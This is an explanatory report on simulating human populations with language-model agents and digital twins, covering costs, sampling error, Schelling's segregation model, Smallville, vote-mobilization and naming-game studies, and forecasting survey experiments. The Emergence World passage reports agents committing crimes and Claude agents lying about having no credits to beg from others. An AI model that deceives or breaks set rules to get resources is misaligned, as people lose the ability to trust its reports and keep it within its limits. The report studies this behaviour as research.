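
| Cost of one decision | One simulated day | One simulated year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 cents (interview twins, 2026) | $2.4 billion | $876 billion |
| 0.01 cents ($0.10 per million tokens) | $80 million | $29 billion |
| 0.001 cents | $8 million | $2.9 billion |
| 0.0001 cents | $0.8 million | $290 million |

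At the 2026 price, the $100 million that Park imagines spending on a single run would buy about one hour of simulated life. If the price of an answer fell tenfold every year, the same money would buy a year of simulated life in about four years. The cost also depends heavily on what the twins do. If each made only one decision a day, it would fall by a factor of 100. If they talked in groups of ten, the model would have to process every message for nine listeners.

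Light Society avoids most of this computation because looking up an entry in a table takes almost none. This would not work for eight billion individual twins, because a table of every pair of people, even without their opinions, would need 64 billion billion entries.

Computing could therefore become affordable within a few years, while recruitment would still take centuries at anything like its current pace.

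### A sample instead of a copy

Most questions about a large population do not require a copy of everyone. If a fraction p of people would say yes, and a pollster asks n people chosen at random, the result will be within this margin of the truth about 95% of the time:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The formula does not include population size, so a sample of 2,500 people represents eight billion about as well as it represents one million, as long as the sample is a small part of the whole. The next table gives the margin for an evenly divided population, with costs based on the same $60 per interview and 0.3 cents per decision as before.

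| Number of twins | Margin of error | Interview payments | Computing per simulated day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.1 points | $60,000 | $300 |
| 2,500 | 2.0 points | $150,000 | $750 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 point | $600,000 | $3,000 |
| 8 billion | None | $480 billion | $2.4 billion |

These margins cover only random sampling error and assume that each twin answers as its person would. If the model's mistakes typically put the estimate off by five points, 1,000 twins will typically be off by about 5.2 points (√(5² + 1.6²)) and eight billion by 5.0. It makes more sense to spend the money on better twins than on more twins, or to ask some real people the same question and use their answers to correct the result.

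Larger samples are useful for comparing groups. A thousand people in each of the world's roughly 195 countries would make 195,000 twins, which is within Simile's current range. Recruiting them at 50,000 people a week would take about four weeks, if Simile could reach people equally easily in every country. For a rare group, such as people with an uncommon disease, recruiting several hundred members directly is cheaper than interviewing millions of people to find enough of them.

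The argument for a sample is weaker when people influence one another. If 2,500 twins stand for the whole world, each represents 3.2 million people. When one of them decides to withdraw money from a bank, 3.2 million simulated depositors do so at the same moment. A programmer can split each twin into many slightly different copies, but the differences are the programmer's guesses. A simulation may also miss someone whose unusual position makes them important, such as the only trader who links two markets.

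A full copy would not automatically solve this problem. It would also need a record of who knows, trusts and works with whom. Light Society had to invent those connections for its billion agents. Even with the right connections, the agents might not influence one another as people do.

### People missing from the data

Random sampling works only if everyone has a chance of being chosen. When some people have none, the error is

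share of people missing × difference between their average and everyone else's.

Suppose a quarter of the world's people cannot take part, and support for some policy is 20 points lower among them than among the rest. Any estimate that leaves them out will be five points too high, whether it uses a thousand twins or six billion.

Joining a survey panel usually requires an internet connection, some free time and fluency in a language the panel supports. Roughly two billion people are not online. Light Society's results changed with the language of conversation, so translating everyone's interviews into English could change how twins behave.

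Existing records are no more complete. The real people in MatrAIx's public release are mostly people who are notable enough for a Wikipedia article, work with computers or have reviewed products on Amazon. The researchers filled the gaps with generated profiles to match the world's regions and age groups. So the people we have the least evidence about are the most likely to be represented by a program's assumptions. Matching four broad traits does not correct this, because a generated profile can have the age, region and gender of a farmer in rural Chad without containing anything a farmer there has said.

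Children are missing from almost all of these projects, although about three in ten people are under 18. Children affect what their families buy, where their families live and how diseases spread. A two-hour interview about their life and politics would not suit a six-year-old, and a parent would have to consent.

Finally, some adults will refuse to take part. Simile could use the twins of similar people to represent them, much as pollsters give some respondents extra weight. That may produce accurate totals, but the people who refused would have no twins. Even with unlimited money and computing power, a company that respects refusals would have only a very large sample of the population.

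## What happens when simulated people interact

Social scientists simulated how people react to one another decades before language models existed. In their agent-based models, many simulated individuals follow simple rules while researchers observe the whole group. Sometimes the group produces a pattern that isn't written into any individual's rules, which researchers call emergence.

### Schelling's segregation model

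In *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), the economist Thomas Schelling used such a model to study how neighbourhoods become divided by race. He started with 35 stars and 35 zeros in a row, in random order. Each one moved if fewer than half of its eight nearest neighbours were of its own kind.

The same thing happens in a smaller example. Twelve households, six of type A and six of type B, live in a ring around a lake. Each is content if at least two of its four nearest neighbors, two on each side, are of its own type. A household that isn't content moves to the nearest gap where it would be.

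| | Households in order | Not content |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A A B A B B A B A B A B | 3rd, 4th, 7th, 12th |
| The 3rd moves one place right | A A A B B B A B A B A B | 7th, 12th |
| The 7th moves two places right | A A A B B B B A A B A B | 8th, 10th, 12th |
| The 10th moves two places left | A A A B B B B B A A A B | 12th |
| The 12th moves three places left | A A A B B B B B B A A A | None |

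After four moves, all the As lived side by side, and so did all the Bs. The average share of a household's nearest neighbours that were of its own type rose from 42% to 75%, although no household asked for more than half. Everyone would also have been content if the two types had alternated around the lake. But the households cared only about their own surroundings, and one household's move could upset others. When the seventh household moved, two households that had been content no longer were.

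Schelling concluded that we usually can't infer people's motives from the pattern they produce together. Someone who saw only the last row might think that As and Bs refuse to live near each other. Anyone testing a simulation faces the same problem, because a simulated city can end up as divided as the real one even if its residents have different motives from the real residents. The simulation may then wrongly predict the effects of a new housing policy.

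Schelling deliberately left out organised discrimination and differences in income, and did not claim that individual choices mattered more than either. *The Schelling Model* (2012), an online note, calls the model extremely beautiful but unrelated to how racial segregation in America actually arose. Park told Sequoia Capital that each resident in such a model was just a red or blue dot. He wants to run the same kind of simulation with agents as complex as real people.

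### From a forum to a small town

When a language model plays each character, researchers no longer need to write a rule for every reaction. Park's group first took this approach in *Social Simulacra* (2022), which simulated an imaginary web forum. A designer described the forum's purpose, rules and some typical members, and GPT-3 generated thousands of members along with their posts, replies and abuse. Participants often could not tell the result from a real community, and designers used it to improve their forums. Park recalled that members of a simulated forum about sightseeing in Pittsburgh started planning trips together. But the members kept no memories, so they could not develop over time.

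In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) gave a memory to each agent in Smallville, a town that looks like a simple video game. Each agent started with a paragraph about its job, character and relationships, and GPT-3.5 generated what it would do and say next.

The program records everything an agent observes as a sentence, such as "The refrigerator is empty". The list soon becomes too long for the prompt, so the program scores each memory and retrieves those with the highest scores:

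score = recency + importance + relevance

- Recency starts at 1 and shrinks by 0.5% for every hour of game time since the agent last used the memory.
- Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns to each new memory. Tidying a room got a 2, and asking a crush out on a date got an 8.
- Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation. The program converts both into lists of numbers and calculates how similar the lists are.

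Before adding the three scores, the program rescales each one so that the lowest value among the agent's memories becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. In the following example, which uses invented figures, a café owner named Isabella is deciding what to do for a party.

| Memory | Hours since last use | Importance | Relevance | Rescaled and added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The refrigerator is empty | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.0 + 0.0 + 0.0 = 1.0 |
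| Isabella and Maria talked about the party | 10 | 6 | 0.8 | 0.7 + 0.7 + 1.0 = 2.4 |
| A friend told Isabella about a break-up | 30 | 8 | 0.3 | 0.0 + 1.0 + 0.2 = 1.2 |

The conversation about the party comes first. The break-up outranks the refrigerator even though it happened more than a day ago, because it is so important.

Agents with only these raw memories were poor at drawing conclusions. When the researchers asked an agent named Klaus whom he would spend an hour with, he chose a neighbour he often passed but hardly knew. So two or three times a day, when enough important things have happened, the program has the model reflect. The model reads the agent's 100 latest memories, suggests three questions about them, retrieves memories relevant to each question and writes down conclusions. These conclusions become memories too, so later reflections can build on them. With reflection, Klaus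 chose Maria, who shared his interest in research.

The agents also needed plans. Without a plan, Klaus ate lunch at 12:00, then again at 12:30 and 1:00, because lunch was a plausible activity each time. The model therefore outlines each day in five to eight parts, then breaks each part into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. If the agent notices something unexpected, the model can change the plan.

### A party and an election in Smallville

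The researchers gave Isabella the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party at her café, and another agent, Sam, the idea of running for mayor. At first no other agent knew of either plan. After two simulated days, 13 of the 25 agents knew about the party and 8 knew that Sam was running. The researchers found the conversation in which each agent had learned the news, so none had made it up. Of the 300 possible pairs of agents, the number who knew each other rose from about 50 to 222.

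Five of the 12 agents who had heard about the party from others came. Of the seven who didn't, three said they were busy, including a painter preparing for a show. The other four said they were interested but had not planned to go.

No one had scripted the invitations, so the party is an example of emergence. But the researchers did not compare Smallville with a real town, so we can't tell whether news spread at a realistic speed. It may well have spread too easily, because the agents were unusually cooperative. When other agents suggested that Isabella add a Shakespeare reading or a professional networking event to her party, she rarely refused, although neither suited her character. She later said she was very interested in literature.

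To test the agents more formally, the researchers asked them questions such as what they would do if their breakfast were burning. One hundred people ranked the answers by how believable they were. The full system's answers came first, ahead of those from versions without reflection, planning or memory. They also ranked above answers by people who had watched a replay of an agent's life and written in its voice. These writers were ordinary online workers, so the result does not show that the agents were more believable than characters written by skilled authors.

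Believability was the right goal for characters in a game, and the researchers compared their agents to animated Disney characters. A forecast also has to be accurate, which they did not test. They could not have compared Isabella's agent with a real person, because Isabella is fictional.

Much of the later research has the same weakness. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), a systematic review, found that researchers had not done enough to check such simulations against reality. It warns that language models may make this harder, because nobody can read a model's rules the way they can read Schelling's. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) calls for separate evidence that the agents, their influence on one another and the group's overall behaviour each match reality.

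### An election with 20,000 simulated voters

On the day of the 2010 US midterm elections, researchers tested two messages on 61 million Facebook users. One encouraged people to vote. The other also showed them which of their friends had already voted, and only this one clearly raised turnout. Shirani and Bayati (2025) tried to reproduce the experiment with LLM agents in *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents*.

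The simulation had 20,000 agents, with profiles from US census data and connections from part of the real Twitter network. Better-educated agents ran on more capable versions of GPT-4.1. Over 30 simulated days, the agents read posts, liked or replied to some of them, followed one another and reported how likely they were to vote. The social message showed each agent how many others planned to vote and the names of up to six of them it followed.

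In the simulation, as on Facebook, the social message worked much better than the plain one. But the simulation was wrong about the size of the effect and about how much of it came from people influencing one another.

| Effect of the social message | Facebook, 2010 | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect on turnout, in percentage points | 0.39 | 3.9 |
| Extra votes through other people for each direct extra vote | 4.7 | 0.4 |

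In the real experiment, more than 80% of the additional votes came from people influencing one another, whereas in the simulation about 70% came directly from the message. A campaign that relied on the simulation would try to show the message to as many people as possible, but it might do better to show it to people whose friends listen to them.

Shirani and Bayati suggest several reasons for the differences. The agents saw the message for up to a month, whereas Facebook users saw it on one day. The agents also had nothing to distract them and no relationships outside the network. Shirani gave an example of a real connection: "if I see my wife vote, that means a lot to me" (Kwok, 2025, *Researchers Build a Virtual World to Run Experiments Over and Over*). These explanations are plausible, but the study did not test them, for example by showing agents the message on only one day.

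Shirani and Bayati also conclude that agents' stated intentions reliably predict their votes. But the election-day prompt included each agent's latest stated likelihood of voting, with a request to take it into account. This removed much of the gap between what people say and what they do.

### Groups with biases their members lack

Testing agents one at a time can miss errors that appear only in a group. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) found such an error with a simple game. In each round, a program picked two of 24 agents at random, and each chose a name from a list. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five rounds and did not know it belonged to a larger group.

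The groups soon agreed on a single name, as human groups do in similar experiments. Some names won far more often than others, although all were just letters of the alphabet and should have been equally likely to win. This happened even with models whose agents had shown no clear preference on their first turn.

The researchers traced how this happened with a Llama model that had only two names to choose from, Q and M. Agents with no memories chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. The bias appeared once agents had failed to match a partner. Agents that failed first with M and then with Q chose M 84.8% of the time in the third round. If the letters were equivalent, agents that failed in the opposite order would have chosen Q just as often, but they did so only 45.1% of the time. By the third round, agents chose M 56.3% of the time overall. This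 made M more likely to succeed, so agents chose it even more often, until the whole group used it.

Ashery and colleagues also tested how many agents it takes to overturn a convention by always using the other name. In one experiment with people, about 25% of the group was enough. For the models, the share ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which name the group already used. One Llama population abandoned its less favoured name without any agents assigned to always use the other.

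The AI agents in the study had no profiles and did not simulate people. The study still matters for Simile, because a population of twins could drift towards a particular brand or rumour once the twins start talking to each other, even if each was based on an interview and showed no bias when checked separately. Errors in individual twins, like those in the Columbia study, would be in addition to this drift.

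### The same town with different models

The company Emergence AI ran a larger experiment in a simulated town with a police station, a library and a town hall. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) put ten agents with jobs such as scientist and conflict mediator in the town for 15 days. The agents needed energy to survive and could propose and vote on laws. Rules prohibited theft, violence and arson. The researchers ran the town separately with four language models, then with a mixture of all four. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) reports how many crimes the agents committed under each of the four models.

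| Model | Agents alive after 15 days | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 |
| Mixture of the four | 3 | 237 |

The Grok agents all died within four days. The GPT-5-mini agents lasted about a week and never cast a vote. The Claude agents voted yes 98% of the time on 58 proposals, but also told the most verified lies. In 18 cases, an agent begged others for credits, claiming to have none when the town's records showed that it had some.

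The agents also behaved differently when they shared a town with agents running on other models. Crimes made up 4.6% of Grok agents' actions in the all-Grok town, but 0.4% in the mixed town. Testing an agent only among copies of itself may therefore not show how it will behave among different agents.

Emergence AI built the town to study AI agents and did not present the results as predictions about people. But the experiment is a warning for anyone who uses a similar town to make such predictions. Every version had the same jobs, rules and starting conditions, and only the models differed. The researchers ran each version several times and got broadly the same outcome each time, so chance alone does not explain the differences between versions.

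If a simulated town is peaceful with one model and violent with another, at least one result is wrong, and we can't find out which without checking them against how real people behave. Simile can reply that it trains its own models on human behaviour instead of using an off-the-shelf AI assistant. That could remove some of the differences, but the company would still need to test groups as well as individuals.

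Even with a single model, a small choice such as how a prompt is formatted can greatly change how agents behave. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had agents play ten rounds of a game in which both players benefit from cooperating but each can gain more by betraying a cooperative partner. They described the same strategic player in ordinary prose, a bulleted list or a table. Changing the format shifted the cooperation rate by as much as 76 percentage points with GPT-5.2, but by only one point with another model. The researchers ran each version 30 times, so they could rule out chance as the cause of the large difference, which testing only one format would not have revealed.

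### Questions that converge and questions that diverge

Sonya Huang of Sequoia Capital asked Park whether errors accumulate when one imperfect agent influences another. He said it depends on the question. For some questions, simulations converge on the same answer despite small errors in the agents. For instance, when people form a network, a few end up with far more connections than the rest. Park said this always happens in simulations that reproduce human behaviour accurately enough.

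For other questions, small differences make each run turn out differently. Park's examples were whether the First World War was inevitable and who will win an election. For these, he would run the simulation perhaps 100 times, count how often each outcome occurs and calculate how confident to be in that count. He also finds the variety useful, because people could study how each outcome came about and prepare for several of them.

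The distinction is useful, but it is hard to know in advance which kind a question is. The households around the lake seem to converge on segregation when each wants at least two neighbours of its own type. If each were content with one, nobody would move, because every household starts with at least one, and the two types would stay mixed. A small error about people's tolerance can thus change the result completely. Park acknowledged that researchers do not yet have a mathematical way to tell which simulations will converge.

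Simulations run with different models can also agree on one question and disagree on a closely related one. In the naming game, every model's agents settled on a shared name, so it seems safe to predict that some convention will emerge. But which name won depended on the model. Companies will often care more about the second kind of question, because they already know that some brands become popular and want to find out whether theirs will.

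Convergence can make an error harder to notice. If every run ends with the same name because the model is biased towards it, the agreement looks like evidence that real people would choose it too.

Running a simulation many times does not solve this problem for diverging questions. Suppose two candidates, Smith and Jones, are in a close race. If the real election could be rerun many times, Smith would average 49% of the vote, with chance typically moving the result by about one point, and would win about 16 times in 100. Now suppose the simulated voters lean slightly too far towards Smith, who averages 52% with the same amount of chance. Smith wins about 98 of 100 simulated elections.

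| | Smith's average share | Smith's wins in 100 elections |
|---|---|---|
| Real voters | 49% | 16 |
| Simulated voters | 52% | 98 |

Ten thousand runs would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong probability. Park mentioned bootstrap resampling, which repeatedly samples the existing runs to estimate how much the count could vary by chance. Those samples all contain the same lean towards Smith, so the method cannot detect it. The billion-agent simulation had the same limitation, because its five runs agreed almost perfectly but were not checked against real people.

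A better test varies the model, the wording of the profiles and the connections between agents as well as the random choices. Ye and colleagues recommend such checks, and stricter ones when a simulation will guide policy than when it only suggests ideas. If Smith wins under every reasonable variation, the forecast deserves more trust. It could still be wrong, because companies train their models on much of the same text, which can lead the models to make the same mistake.

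Simulations may also produce too narrow a range of outcomes. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites a review in which most studies that measured variation found less among simulated people than among real ones. The Columbia study also found this. A simulation that lacks the most nervous depositors could show no bank runs in 100 trials and give the bank false confidence.

### The objection to social physics

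Park's comparison with CERN assumes that a large enough experiment can uncover how society works, as CERN uncovers how particles behave. In *Social Physics in the Age of Generative AI*, Törnberg and Uitermark (2026) trace this ambition to the French philosopher Auguste Comte. He hoped that a science of society, which he called social physics, would discover laws that governments could use to rule more rationally. Törnberg and Uitermark argue that each new method has revived this hope and that the results have been modest.

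Törnberg and Uitermark's main argument is that people can learn about any regularity in their own behaviour and then change how they behave. In a physical system, they write, "the components do not read the papers written about them." Nations, money and markets, unlike an electron's charge, also depend on what people believe about them. A banknote is worth something only as long as others will accept it. They conclude that there can be no social laws in the strong sense.

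They do see language models as an advance over Schelling's stars and zeros. Agents that use language can discuss a norm, reinterpret it and persuade others to abandon it, so a simulation might show how a new belief takes hold. But their behaviour is harder to explain, and clear explanations made the older models valuable. A household in Schelling's model moves because it has too few neighbours of its own type, while the cause of a language-model agent's move is hard to find among the model's billions of numbers.

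Törnberg and Uitermark also warn of theory leakage, in which agents recognise a famous experiment and act out its published result. The Columbia twins seem to have done this with organ donation. Theory leakage may also be part of the reason the 20,000 simulated voters responded more to the social message, since the Facebook study is well known.

Their final objection concerns power, institutions and inequality. Schelling's model takes two groups and their preferences as given, but a historian of segregation would want to explain how those groups and preferences arose. A simulation that shows segregation emerging from individual choices alone can obscure the laws, landlords and lenders that helped produce it.

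They go too far when they write that the new simulations "do not begin to address" such structures. The town in *Emergence World* had laws, unequal wealth, and votes that could change the rules for everyone. But its designers decided what the town hall could do and how agents got their energy. A simulation can show how people behave under such institutions, but not why a real society has the ones it does.

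The argument about social laws matters less for much of what Simile sells. To predict how customers will react to new packaging next month, a company only needs them to behave much as they do now. The objection is more serious for Park's larger questions about money and democracy, because the answers depend on beliefs and institutions that change over decades and that the forecasts themselves could help change.

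### Forecasts that change what people do

Publishing a forecast can make it wrong. Suppose 10% of a bank's customers would withdraw their money this month if nobody published a forecast. Publishing one makes some of the others nervous, so the share who withdraw becomes 10% plus half the predicted share.

| Published forecast | Share who withdraw |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| 10% | 15% |
| 15% | 17.5% |
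| 20% | 20% |

Suppose a simulator correctly predicts, in private, that 10% of a bank's customers will withdraw their money. If the bank publishes that forecast, it becomes wrong, because the forecast changes how many customers withdraw. The only published forecast that would come true is 20%, and publishing it would double the number of withdrawals.

In other cases, more than one forecast would come true if published. Suppose 10% of a bank's customers would withdraw their money anyway, but all of them would if the forecast were above 30%. Forecasts of 10% and 100% would then both be correct, so whoever publishes the forecast effectively decides whether the bank survives.

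A simulator's developers could try to account for people's reactions to its forecasts by showing each forecast to the simulated customers and adjusting it until it matches what they do. But the simulated customers would have to react as real people would, and there is little evidence yet about how people respond to a simulator's forecasts. Their response would also change with the simulator's reputation. People might ignore its first warning about a bank, but after it had been right about two banks, they might rush to withdraw their money from the next one it warned about.

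A company that tests an advert on digital twins can avoid some of these problems by keeping the result private, because its customers cannot react to a forecast they have not seen. But widespread use of simulations can change behaviour even when every result stays private. Simile already simulates the analysts who question companies on earnings calls. If most executives rehearsed with such a system, real analysts would hear polished answers to their usual questions. They would then have a reason to ask different ones, and records of earlier calls would become less useful for predicting the next.

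## Social science: forecasting experiments before running them

Simulations of whole societies are hard to check because history happens only once. Simulations of survey experiments are easier to check because researchers have run thousands of these experiments and know the results. In a typical one, some participants read a message about vaccines or climate change, others don't, and everyone answers the same questions. The difference between the two groups' average answers is the effect of the message.

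### Seventy experiments and GPT-4's forecasts

For *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (*Nature*, July 2026), Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments with 119,330 American participants. All 70 used nationally representative samples, and the original researchers had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only the comparisons that worked. Most experiments compared several messages or measured several outcomes, so the archive contains 469 effects.

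The forecasts came from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The researchers turned its answers into predicted effects in four steps:

1. They gave GPT-4 a description of a hypothetical American, the text that one group of participants had seen and a survey question, and asked how that person would answer.
2. They repeated this for a representative mix of Americans and for each group in the experiment.
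3. They subtracted one group's average simulated answer from the other's.
4. They compared this predicted effect with the real one.

For example, if simulated participants rate a carbon tax at 50 out of 100 without a message and 58 with it, the predicted effect is 8 points. The method doesn't need digital twins, because only the averages matter.

*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the study by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and real effects. The *Nature* version, which uses slightly different data, also reports a strong correlation and finds GPT-4 about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. Robb Willer, a co-author of both versions, owns shares in Simile.

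But GPT-4 consistently overestimated the size of the effects. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology who wrote a commentary on the study, estimates that the predictions were about twice the real size. A high correlation doesn't rule this out, because doubling every prediction leaves the correlation unchanged.

### Ranking messages within one experiment

A correlation across many experiments can also be high even when the forecasts don't help choose a message. In this invented example, two experiments test three messages each, with effects measured in points on a 100-point scale.

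| | Experiment 1: A | B | C | Experiment 2: D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 1 | 2 | 3 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Predicted effect | 3 | 2 | 1 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

The correlation across all six messages is 0.95, because the model correctly predicts that the second experiment will have much larger effects. But within each experiment it ranks the messages in the reverse of their true order. A health ministry that relied on its forecasts for the first experiment would choose message A, the least effective of the three.

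Megastudies are closer to the choice the ministry faces. A megastudy is a large experiment that tests many treatments against the same outcome, such as 25 ways of reducing hostility between Democrats and Republicans. Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 15 megastudies with 606 effects. The correlations were lower than in the main archive but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts, so predicting which of many similar treatments works best is apparently hard for experts too.

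### Results that GPT-4 could not have memorised

If GPT-4 had read about an experiment during training, it could have recalled the result instead of predicting it. The researchers therefore looked separately at studies that had not been published or posted online by GPT-4's training cutoff. The correlation remained high for these studies, and in the earlier version it was 0.90, slightly higher than for the whole archive. Luke Hewitt, one of the two lead authors, said in Katharine Miller's *Social Science Moves In Silico* (2025) that many people would have expected the model to fail on new experiments.

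This is good evidence that GPT-4 did not simply look up the answers. It could still have learned from earlier studies of similar messages, as a human expert does. That is a legitimate way to forecast, but it will fail when a new experiment contradicts the earlier ones, as it did for the Columbia twins that responded to the accuracy prompt.

Newer models are harder to test this way because their training data includes more of the published experiments and some can search the web. Hewitt suggests building an archive of studies that have never been online. Researchers could also test any model by publishing its forecasts of experiments that nobody has run yet.

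Another approach is to change the information in the prompt and see whether the prediction changes. *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) did this with data from 125 countries, reversing the figures for people's own willingness to act so that countries with high willingness appeared to have low willingness. The average error rose from 13.2 to 18.5 percentage points for the GPT model, but only from 5.4 to 6.2 for Claude. The reversal would have made no difference if the models had relied only on memorized values for each country, so both used the information in the prompt, though Claude's predictions depended less on this figure.

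### SocSci210: what 26% and 13% measure

GPT-4 made its forecasts without any special training on experiments. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such training helps. Joon Sung Park and Michael Bernstein of Simile are two of the paper's four authors. Its dataset, SocSci210, contains 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. The experiments all come from an American programme, funded by the National Science Foundation, that runs social scientists' experiments on nationally representative samples.

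An AI agent converted each response into the same format: the participant's demographic profile, what they had read, the question and their answer. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open model, on 170 of the experiments and tested it on the other 40. They reported that its predictions were 26% better aligned with people's answers than the original model's, and 13% better than GPT-4o's.

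These percentages do not mean that the model got 26% more answers right. They are reductions in the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the simulated answers would have to move along the scale, on average, to produce the real distribution. For a scale with K answers,

W = (|F₁ − G₁| + |F₂ − G₂| + … + |Fₖ₋₁ − Gₖ₋₁|) ÷ (K − 1), where k = K.

Here F₁ is the share of people who chose the lowest answer, F₂ the share who chose one of the two lowest, and so on, and the Gs are the same shares for the simulated participants. Suppose every person answers 7 on a scale from 1 to 7 and every simulated participant answers 6. The total variation distance is 1, its maximum, but the Wasserstein distance is only 1/6, or about 0.17, because each answer has to move one of the scale's six steps.

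The next table gives the average distance over the 40 unseen experiments and what it would mean on a seven-point scale.

| Method | Distance | Points on a 1–7 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 0.205 | 1.23 |
| Spreading answers evenly over the scale | 0.203 | 1.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.174 | 1.04 |
| Original Qwen model, told to reason first | 0.166 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o with five example answers | 0.161 | 0.97 |
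| Fine-tuned Qwen model | 0.151 | 0.91 |
| Resampling the real participants | 0.125 | 0.75 |

The 26% is the fall from the original model's 0.205 to the fine-tuned model's 0.151, and the 13% is the difference between GPT-4o's 0.174 and the fine-tuned model's 0.151. The conference version's abstract gives 36% and 15%, but the detailed results support the lower figures. The original model was a weak starting point, since it did no better than spreading answers evenly. Telling it to reason before answering achieved most of the improvement without any fine-tuning. Giving GPT-4o five example answers to a similar question reduced the fine-tuned model's advantage over it from 13% to about 6%.

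Fine-tuning made predictions about individuals slightly worse, lowering accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5% on the closeness measure that the Columbia study also used. This can happen when a model learns to reproduce the variety in people's answers but not to match each answer to the right person. Suppose a third of participants answer 3, a third answer 4 and a third answer 5, and nothing in their profiles predicts which answer each person gives. A model that always answers 4 misses all the variety but is wrong by only 0.67 points on average, while one that assigns 3, 4 and 5 at random in equal numbers gets the distribution exactly right but is wrong by 0.89 points. Another type of fine-tuning, which taught the model to distinguish one participant's answer from another's, raised individual accuracy to 74.0%, but the distance was 0.181, worse than GPT-4o's.

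The largest gain came from training the model on part of the same experiment. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama model on three quarters of the conditions (the different versions that participants saw) and tested it on the rest. The distance fell by 71%, to less than the distance obtained by resampling the real participants. A researcher who has tested 20 messages might therefore be able to predict the effect of a 21st.

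Testing that hope requires a different measure, because the distance measures how people answer within each condition, while an experiment measures the difference between conditions. If support for a policy is 50% without a message and 53% with it, a model that predicts 51% for both groups is close to both figures but predicts no effect. Copying the answers from the conditions already tested might also score well, and the researchers did not include that comparison. Ashokkumar and colleagues measured the effects directly, so their study is better evidence of whether a model can choose between treatments.

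### Choosing designs

The simplest use of a forecast is to choose which treatments to test on people. A team with 40 possible messages and enough money to test five could simulate all 40 and test the five with the largest predicted effects. The model overstates every effect, but that matters little as long as it ranks the messages better than the team would. Hewitt told Miller that before running any new experiment on climate attitudes or trust in vaccines, he would simulate it to add to his own intuition. The *Nature* study supports combining the two, because averaging the model's forecasts with people's was more accurate than using either alone.

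Simulation could save even more in group experiments, because researchers have to bring several people together at once. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, simulated three experiments on foreign policy decisions. In one, participants chose how to respond to an epidemic after reading about either the lives they could save or the lives they could lose. People made these decisions alone, in groups of equals, or as leaders with advisers, and GPT-4o played the same roles. The simulation reproduced all three results for individuals and got the direction of the effect right in five of the six comparisons between groups.

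This is encouraging but weak evidence. Random guessing would get at least five of the six directions right about 11% of the time. The human results had also been public since 2022, and the epidemic question is one of the most famous in psychology, so GPT-4o could have learned the answer from its training text.

### Setting sample sizes

An experiment needs more participants to detect a small effect than a large one. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect, each of two equal groups needs about

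n = 16 ÷ d²

people, where d is the effect size as Cohen's d. If a model predicts 0.4 and the real effect is 0.2, the researchers will recruit 100 people per group when they need 400. Their chance of detecting the effect is then about 29%.

The amount by which models overstate effects varies from system to system, so researchers can't correct the predictions by halving them all. The interview twins' overstatement grew when the researchers switched to a newer model, and Kolluri and colleagues cite earlier work in which overstatement ranged from twofold to tenfold. The formula for sample size divides by the square of the effect size, so a tenfold overstatement would make the sample a hundred times too small. A forecast can show which effects are likely to be larger than others, but researchers still need earlier human results to convert it into a sample size.

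### Flagging surprising results

Nobody can afford to repeat every published study, but forecasts could also help researchers decide which findings to check by identifying the most doubtful ones. *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a large project that repeated studies in economics, education, business, sociology and political science.

Suppose that 50 of 100 findings are sound, and that a model's forecasts agree with 40 of the sound findings and 20 of the unsound ones. A replication team that checks the 40 findings the model disagrees with would find 30 unsound ones, compared with about 20 if it picked 40 findings at random.

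| | Model agrees | Model disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Sound findings | 40 | 10 |
| Unsound findings | 20 | 30 |

The ten sound findings that contradict the model's forecasts may be the most valuable, because they are both true and unexpected. Such a contradiction is a good reason to repeat a study, but not to reject it. If journals used forecasts to decide what to publish, they would turn these findings away. The model would also miss well-known unsound findings, since its training text presents many of them as facts.

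### Correcting twins with 200 real people

When researchers need an actual estimate rather than a list of ideas to test, they can use a small real sample to correct a large simulated one, like the pollster who subtracted six points in the earlier example. Suppose 60% of 10,000 digital twins say yes to a question. Among 200 other people who also have twins, 50% say yes but 58% of their twins do. Subtracting this 8-point error gives

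60% − (58% − 50%) = 52%.

The calculation works even if the twins are inaccurate, as long as their average error is the same for the 200 people as for everyone else, apart from chance. Choosing the 200 at random from the whole population ensures this. If they are volunteers from the internet, the correction can fail. Suppose the twins are 8 points too high for people who are online but 20 points too high for the quarter of the population who are not. The average error is then 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 20 = 11 points, and the true figure is 49%. The researchers would subtract only 8 points and report a majority of 52%.

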